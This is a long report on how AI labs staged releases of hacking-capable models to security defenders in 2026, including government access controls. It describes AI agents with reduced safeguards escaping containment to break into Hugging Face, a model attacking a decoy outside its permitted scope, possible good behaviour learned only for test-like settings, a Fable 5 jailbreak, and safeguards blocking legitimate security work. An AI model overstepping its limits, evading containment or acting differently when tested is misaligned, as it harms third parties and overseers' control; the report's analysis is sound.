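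By 2025 OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and setting conditions for their release. This is a real improvement on a promise to notice when things change. But the framework covers severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not harms like GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI could follow it strictly and still miss a harm it had not thought to measure. In 2023 the company also proposed that developers submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, which would at least let someone with no commercial stake in the release see the evidence.

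### Harm before release

All five premises concern systems that people outside the company use. OpenAI can run a stronger model internally for months, or never release it, while the public gets used to a weaker one. This weakens the claim that society adapts by experience, because lawmakers who try ChatGPT do not learn what the company's staff know about its unreleased models.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that several models with reduced safeguards took part and got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. A highly capable internal research model was responsible for most of this, and OpenAI had never intended to release it, according to *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents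 Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026).

Customers could not have exposed this fault in time, because the model had none. The incident also casts doubt on OpenAI's list of narrower releases. For a model too dangerous to deploy, OpenAI suggested testing in a secure, controlled setting, but the setting failed in this incident.

The incident is weaker evidence that companies keep far better models to themselves. OpenAI described the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which its government-approved partners had been using since June. Models of similar size can differ in ability, but the reduced safeguards and faulty isolation may have contributed to the incident at least as much as any such difference.

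OpenAI had some warning before the break-in. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report traces the behaviour to May, more than two months earlier, and adds that OpenAI regarded the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what happened, but according to Fortune (2026), it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Outsiders depend largely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks.

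A defender of release could use this comparison to argue that public scrutiny leads to faster correction. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days when the public was watching, but behaviour that only its staff could see went uncorrected for weeks. The two faults are very different, and flattery is much easier to spot. Still, in both cases people or systems inside OpenAI had detected signs of trouble before the harm occurred. Outside scrutiny may help mainly by making a company act on what it already knows, and auditors could provide some of that scrutiny without a public release.

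### Sutskever's straight shot

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, at first chose the opposite plan. In June 2024, about a month after leaving OpenAI, he announced Safe Superintelligence Inc., which would build superintelligence without selling anything along the way. The company called this a "straight-shot" approach, with a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. Maginative quotes him as saying the company would do nothing else until it had one.

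The company intended to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and it expected to manage this because it would be free of short-term commercial pressure. That pressure is a weak point in OpenAI's method, because the releases OpenAI learns from also earn it money. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users liked it. But if a company releases nothing, outsiders have little chance to check whether its safety is ahead of its capabilities.

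When Patel asked in November 2025 whether the straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in staying out of what he called the rat race and coming out only when ready. But he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He said this change might affect his company's plans.

His reason was that people, including most AI developers, cannot imagine very powerful AI. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is interesting but doesn't compare to seeing an AI do it. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, companies would become far more careful, fierce competitors would work together on safety, and governments and the public would want to act. This resembles the early warning in Alexander's list, except that the warning might come from a demonstration instead of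 a disaster.

OpenAI wants people to use its systems so that it can find faults and society can adjust. Sutskever mainly wants people to believe that powerful AI is coming, which may require much less access. A company could show legislators what a model does, or let a few outside scientists work with it, without selling it to hundreds of millions of people. His prediction about caution is also uncertain. OpenAI was testing its models because it knew they could find and exploit security flaws, yet it still missed the warnings before the Hugging Face incident.

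Sutskever denied that the straight shot meant releasing a finished superintelligence in one day. He thought any plan would include a gradual release, and the open question was what to release first. He imagined something like a brilliant 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, who would learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. His position is therefore closer to OpenAI's than his company's slogan suggests. But OpenAI's argument depends on the stakes being low at first, and they would be high from the start if his company's first release were far more capable than ChatGPT was in 2022, as it would be under his plan.

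### Brundage's judgement of readiness

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left the company in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other teams. Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had already left by that August. Fortune's sources also said that employees had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its original launch, which came a year before the flattering update.

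When Brundage left OpenAI, he judged that neither it nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. Although ChatGPT had been public for nearly two years by then, his judgement does not show that iterative deployment had failed to prepare people, because AGI had not arrived and the preparation might have been unfinished. Brundage himself distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He was less definite about the second, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

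## Releases to security defenders first, April to November 2026

In 2025 OpenAI suggested limiting a risky model to trusted users. A year later Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all doing this because their newest models had become very good at finding flaws in software. They wanted the people who repair such flaws to get access first.

Selected defenders get to use the model first. The company then releases a version with safeguards to the public. Vetted security professionals keep a less restricted version, because their work involves many of the requests that the safeguards block. For instance, someone testing a bank's defences has to attempt a break-in.

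This design helps only if defenders can fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model, either from another developer or by bypassing the safeguards. The length of the head start has varied a lot.

| Model | Defenders got access | Public got access | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | 7 April | 9 June (Fable 5) | 63 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |
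| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Approved customers only | Open-ended |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first group had eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

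Anthropic had by then used Mythos Preview for a few weeks and found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Each project's maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it.

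Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, any developer that builds a better programming assistant will probably also build a better hacking tool, even if it doesn't intend to.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped eventually to release models of similar ability, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test the safeguards first on a less capable model. It did not specify how well the safeguards had to work, or require defenders to have fixed any particular share of the flaws before release.

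On 22 May 2026, halfway through the 90 days it had allowed itself, Anthropic published a progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing*. It wrote in the report that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which vetted users can get with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, so Fable 5 might also block some legitimate security work. A suspension interrupted public access later in June.

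The safeguards were presumably almost finished in May, since the same progress report anticipated a general release soon. But there was no published pass mark, so Anthropic itself decided that they were now good enough.

The nine weeks were also shorter than the time usually allowed for fixing software flaws. By convention, someone who finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. A maintainer who heard about a flaw on the day Glasswing began could still have been working on it in secret until 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 came out. From 9 June, software still awaiting a fix depended on Fable 5's safeguards for protection.

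Anthropic meanwhile kept adding to the group that faced fewer restrictions. It invited another 150 organisations on 2 June. In August, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes, it gave more defenders access to Mythos 5's security abilities through partners' products and its own code-scanning service. On 6 October it introduced a three-tier verification programme that any security team can apply to, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers. Glasswing began as a temporary head start, but its members' access now looks ongoing.

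### How many flaws did maintainers repair?

After a flaw is found, somebody must confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is and report it. The maintainer must then write and release a patch, and users must install it. Models like Mythos Preview have sped up finding flaws far more than the later steps.

The results are best where the same organisation does most of this work. After a month, Anthropic's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much better the newer model was. But the repairs are evidence of preparation, because they made Firefox users safer.

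Volunteers maintain much open-source software and have to handle other people's security findings on top of their ordinary work. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, paid six security firms to check the results, and tracks the outcome on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shared the figures for 22 May with a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

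| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number still unpatched almost tripled, because the total grew by about 150 a week while maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week.

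In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, it might not have noticed every patch, and maintainers were overloaded. The November figures make the first reason much weaker. By then, every report from before 22 May was over five months old, and even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them.

Some of the remaining reports need no patch. Anthropic sent 1,129 of the early ones without checking them first, because some maintainers preferred that, so they probably include false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell in November because the company had found many duplicate reports and stopped counting them. The security company VulnCheck also found several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, involving the encryption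 software OpenSSL, another company had found the flaw and supplied the fix well before. The true backlog is therefore smaller than 4,458, though it would still be large unless a great many reports were duplicates or false alarms.

A second backlog had built up of possible flaws not yet reported to maintainers. By November Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic had reported only 13% of that number. About two months earlier, VulnCheck had put the share at 9.8%. The security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic could not report all the confirmed flaws, which it attributed to limited capacity. Until maintainers catch up, Anthropic and its contractors hold a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers could exploit if they stole it.

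Reporting flaws faster would not necessarily help. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to slow down so that they could design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure covers only flaws already patched, so the rest will probably take longer on average.

According to the May report, businesses had used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Open-source maintainers, who received Anthropic's reports from a restricted model, had patched less than a third as many by November. Anthropic explained that the businesses were repairing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers. The two figures may cover flaws of very different severity, but they suggest that having enough people to make repairs matters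 more than the choice of model.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI faced the same problem in August while testing GPT-6 Astra. It announced that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". OpenAI delayed Astra and a few days later reorganised Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers.

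Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and OpenAI recommended starting with it for tasks such as reviewing code, responding to incidents and checking patches. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber guardrails OpenAI normally puts around it. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security work, which can go further in proving that a flaw is dangerous.

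In September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" and released it. The public version can do defensive work, but OpenAI made some of the model's hacking abilities harder to access than others, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under this system, a "Critical" rating determines who can use which abilities but does not by itself prevent a model's release.

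The difference between the tiers can be large. In one OpenAI test of advanced security work, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). A defender in the lower tier can therefore look for flaws but may be unable to use the model to show which ones an attacker could exploit. That information is useful when there are too many flaws to repair at once.

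OpenAI gives each tier access to newer models over time. CNA reported that on 5 November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in that tier. If it keeps doing this, the other approved customers will usually be about one model behind the selected ones.

Vetting customers does not help if the model itself exceeds its instructions. An honest security firm could use such a model to test one company's network and find that it had attacked another's. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September for this reason. It therefore also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack a decoy outside the permitted area. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

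This is a big improvement, but OpenAI measured it on its own test. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. The model may therefore have learned to behave well in situations that look like such tests. Reports from customers' networks would be better evidence.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI was promoting it for financial models, scientific work and office documents. So the restriction made ordinary customers wait nearly two months for a product that had little to do with hacking.

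### The Linux figures

In mid-October OpenAI's security team used the model that became GPT-6 Cyber to examine the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers. The work took ten days and about $1.2 million in computing credits, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The model built working exploits for 948 flaws. An exploit is a program that shows an attacker could use a flaw, and each of these would give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

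OpenAI said that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The remaining 360 matches the sum of two figures reported by Help Net Security. By the end of the ten days, Linux maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws, and people were publicly discussing another 299. Others therefore seem to have independently found 38% of the flaws that OpenAI's restricted model found.

That overlap weakens the case for a head start. If so many people were already finding the same flaws, attackers could be finding them too, and keeping GPT-6 Cyber from the public would not prevent that. Some of OpenAI's work also duplicated repairs already under way. Still, 588 flaws that nobody had publicly reported is a large number, and defenders are much better off learning about them from OpenAI than from a criminal's attack.

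By 5 November OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers, each with a proposed patch. If it had disclosed no others, the maintainers had not yet heard about at least 284 of the 588 unknown flaws. OpenAI was reporting the most serious first, as the Linux community had suggested, and sending the rest through partners.

The 61 patches give a rough idea of how long the repairs would take. If the maintainers made all of them during the ten days of OpenAI's work, they were repairing about six flaws of this kind a day. At that rate, the 304 critical findings would take 50 days and all 588 unknown flaws 96 days, assuming no new reports arrived in the meantime. OpenAI's proposed patches could shorten this considerably if they are good, or lengthen it if the maintainers have to correct them.

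In an early run of OpenAI's model, human reviewers found that 20 of the 200 reported successes had used a different flaw from the one being tested. People at OpenAI now review every exploit and patch before sending it to the maintainers. This saves the maintainers time, but the reviews take up OpenAI's staff time, and most people who use AI to find flaws can't spare the time to do the same.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes his weekly update of 8 November, in which he wrote that fixes had begun to arrive faster than new reports and that this "sounds lovely if true". Although he was not certain and was describing a short period just after OpenAI began sending its findings, he is as well placed as anyone to notice such a change.

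Linux is also an unusually favourable case because large companies depend on it and employ people to work on it. Even so, after Glasswing began, LWN, a news site for Linux developers, warned that more security reports would mean more work for already overburdened maintainers. A small project with two volunteers would have a much harder time. Anthropic's figures, which show repairs falling behind, are a better guide to open-source software in general because they cover 680 projects.

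Publishing a patch can also create a new danger, because attackers can study it to work out what was wrong. OpenAI expects that even less capable models may then be able to build exploits. Users who are slow to install patches, such as the hospitals with old systems and busy networks, could be at greater risk after the repair than before it. Anthropic's dashboard tracks flaws only until they are patched, so it does not measure how many people have installed the patches.

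Figures for actual attacks are less reassuring than Torvalds was. According to ITPro, Google's threat researchers found in October that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number attackers were exploiting had risen similarly. The research organisation Epoch AI, which studied disclosures at 21 major software organisations, thought easier discovery almost certainly explained some of the rise in disclosures, though it allowed for other causes. Google's figures don't show that the attackers used AI, but if early access had already put defenders clearly ahead, exploitation should have risen more slowly than disclosure.

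Firefox shows a further limit of early releases to defenders. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws with the help of Mythos Preview in the spring and kept testing with newer models, but GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 more that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, praised the model for finding them in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). His account also implies that a thorough repair with one model leaves work for the next. A developer might therefore need to offer a new head start with every large improvement, which will be tiring for maintainers if the improvements come every few months.

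### Google's thirteen days

Google gave defenders early access through its Fairwind Program. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google repeated the process with Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later, and the public again waited 13 days.

The identical periods suggest that release followed a timetable rather than depending on each model passing a test, though two cases are too few to be sure. Two weeks is enough time to look for obvious faults in the safeguards and scan some important code, but not to repair much. According to Anthropic, maintainers take about 14 days on average to patch a serious flaw, so a defender who reported one on the first day could still have been waiting for the patch when the public got the model.

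Google's case is stronger if the safeguards on the public version provide the real protection and early access is a final check. In that case, 13 days may be reasonable, but "head start", the term Google DeepMind had used for an earlier model, overstates what the schedule can give defenders.

### What early users changed

Early access is supposed to inform the developer as well as protect defenders. In the clearest example, Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's less restricted models on a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the plant's electrical protection. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI said it refined the model's safeguards after these tests. It would be useful to know which requests the refined safeguards blocked that the earlier ones had allowed.

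Anthropic's early users mainly changed how other people use its models. Glasswing partners had developed instructions and software for mapping a large program, searching it and sorting the results. In May, Anthropic began offering these tools to other qualifying customers for use with its public models. This is a benefit of starting with experts, because their methods, unlike the model itself, could spread quickly without much risk. Maintainers' complaints also seem to have influenced Anthropic's reporting, since, according to its dashboard, its teams now consider how many reports a maintainer already has.

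When Google announced Argon, it said testers' feedback would help it adjust the safeguards. Comparing what the safeguards blocked on 30 September and on 13 October would show whether it did.

### Who was left out

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were all American, and most were among the largest technology companies. This follows from the aim of repairing widely used software first. A flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud affects far more people than one in a small firm's booking system, and the makers of such products already have security teams. When Anthropic added 150 organisations in June, it estimated that a major attack on any one of most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

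By that standard, almost every small business is too unimportant to join. Many would gain little from joining anyway, since they run other companies' software and mostly need to install the patches. Small software makers have a better complaint, because they may compete with a Glasswing partner that can search its code with a better model, and customers may prefer the partner for that reason. New members also have to pass Anthropic's security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The requirements are a sensible precaution against theft, but large companies will find them easier to meet.

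Choosing the members also gives a private company considerable power. Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the ones whose software matters most. Withholding the names may protect members from attackers looking for the weakest one, but it also shields Anthropic from awkward questions about who was left out.

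Other countries got access later. The organizations added in June were based in about 15 countries and worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. They reportedly included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Anthropic probably excluded some countries deliberately. When it announced the project, it argued that AI's new hacking abilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep a decisive lead in the technology, so it seems unlikely to give the model to a Chinese software maker. Anyone can install a patch for shared software such as Linux, but securing software that only one country uses, such as its tax system or its hospitals' records, depends on whether someone there has access to the model.

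Open-source maintainers could apply for access from the start, but they usually needed help with repairs more, because they already had more flaws than they could fix. The $100 million in credits paid for using Anthropic's model, which helps people find more flaws, while the cash donations for open-source security came to $4 million. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another $35 million in credits, offered in August to organisations that help maintainers secure their software. Part of it was for repairing flaws and automating patches, which is much closer to what maintainers had asked for.

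OpenAI had already taken a similar approach in June. Under its *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them, then help with the repairs. This seems the best of the measures for open-source software because it supplies engineers' time, but it is expensive and hard to expand as quickly as a model can search.

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA. A defender with a slightly restricted frontier model may still be better off if open-weight models trail it by a few months, but if they are nearly as good, OpenAI is mostly restricting people who follow the rules.

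OpenAI has also backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, International Business Times reports. The subsidy makes access cheaper but doesn't address the shortage of staff. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them, according to CyberScoop. A water company with one security specialist may use a subsidised model to find more flaws but lack the staff to fix them.

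### The charge of marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity, as OpenAI's critics complained in 2019. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, made a similar charge against Anthropic in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, pointed out that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

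Schneier was right about the patches, and by November the situation had improved only slightly. His claim about the model is harder to accept. Anthropic's May report cites two testers who are not part of the company, though Anthropic chose which results to cite. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, and the security company XBOW called it a significant step up over every existing model. Anthropic also conceded part of Schneier's point, writing that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

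If Schneier were right that other models were as good, withholding Mythos would have achieved little, because attackers could have used those models instead. But the case for helping maintainers would have been stronger, since the danger would already have existed.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws, because publishing them would put the software's users at risk. Most of the industry waits to publish for the same reason. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a fingerprint of each finding, a short code calculated from the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed. This lets outsiders catch the company if it invents findings afterwards, but they cannot tell from the code whether a flaw is serious or whether a cheaper model would have found it too.

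OpenAI published its Linux research the day before it launched GPT-6 Cyber and credited the results to an unnamed "upcoming" model. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* said this read like "guerilla marketing". An OpenAI researcher told reporters that the company was devoting a significant amount of its computing power to open-source repairs "fully pro bono". The work could be both marketing and charity, since it gave maintainers hundreds of free reports and proposed patches and gave OpenAI a striking advertisement for about $1.2 million.

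Some press coverage overstated the results. TechRadar's headline credited the model with patching nearly 1,000 flaws, and The Vanguard USA repeated a claim that all the reported flaws had patches. But Help Net Security reported that 61 had been patched after ten days, and OpenAI was still sending reports in November. A reader who saw only the headlines would think Linux was already safe, and might see less need to pay for the remaining repairs.

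## When the government decides who gets access

Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners itself in April 2026. By the end of June, US officials were helping to decide who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The officials had little law or procedure to guide them and treated the two companies very differently.

### The executive order of 2 June

In May, President Trump abandoned a draft order that would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), because he thought companies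 could complete a 30-day review alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch.

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
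3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that this process does not authorise compulsory licences. The test covers only hacking, so a model whose main danger was that it could help someone design a biological weapon might never qualify. The 30 days come before the trusted partners get access, and the order sets no minimum time between their access and the public's.

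Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so the framework did not exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, or when OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department restricted it and Mythos 5 under export-control law. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), any foreign person then needed a licence to use either model, even inside the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because export rules can treat a foreign employee's use of a controlled model as a "deemed export", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

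The US Commerce Department cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

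Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the suspension took almost nothing away from attackers, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this.

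Officials could still have reasonably worried that a broader jailbreak might give the public abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release, since only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic had warned that someone would probably find such a jailbreak eventually. A short suspension is also much easier to reverse than a serious attack, because the model runs on the company's own servers.

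Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. This objection is persuasive because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools;
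- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first.

Export law also fit the problem poorly. It let Commerce act within days, but it distinguishes people by nationality, and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as well as a foreign one. When Commerce lifted the restriction, foreigners regained access along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals.

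Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore it to a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce's letter that day did not mention any change for Fable 5. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if officials trusted the checks on its users more than the safeguards on Fable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

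Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models. It had also promised to work with the government on protocols and to report malicious activity, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian account based on Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

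Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It does so in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. The classifier therefore inconvenienced programmers and probably did little to hinder anyone looking for those flaws.

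### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. On 25 June, Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, The Information reported. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, described a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI only had to inform the government, not get its permission. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI proposed the names and officials approved them.

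OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer and limit the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company complied, but said in its announcement that government control over access should not become "the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners, among others. OpenAI described the preview as the quickest route to a general release while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process.

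Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restriction voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That seems legally right, but refusing would have looked risky, because Altman discussed the model with Lutnick only twelve days after Lutnick's department had restricted a competitor's best product. Fear of the same treatment is not the whole explanation, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic suspension (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

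The restriction may have been broader than it needed to be. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and OpenAI described the strongest, Sol, as its most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that Sol had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself, and rated it below "Critical". The middle version, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. All three versions did much better on a hacking benchmark when they reasoned for longer, so officials had some reason to examine Terra too. But including it in the preview made most customers wait for a cheaper equivalent of a model they already had.

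OpenAI wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Twenty customers can reveal obvious problems, but they are a poor sample of the people who would later use the model, especially if officials chose them for their importance to national security. The government supported a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns. Neither the government nor OpenAI announced a test the model had to pass. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after 13 days.

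Customer checks also don't cover what a developer does with its own models. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### The review since August

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but kept it secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies don't have to publish the results or reveal whether they took part, but Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive".

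The June order therefore remains the best guide to how the review works. The NSA's director decides which models it covers, but the order does not name a single body to run the tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, is one likely tester. According to Anthropic, CAISI found both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help with the testing.

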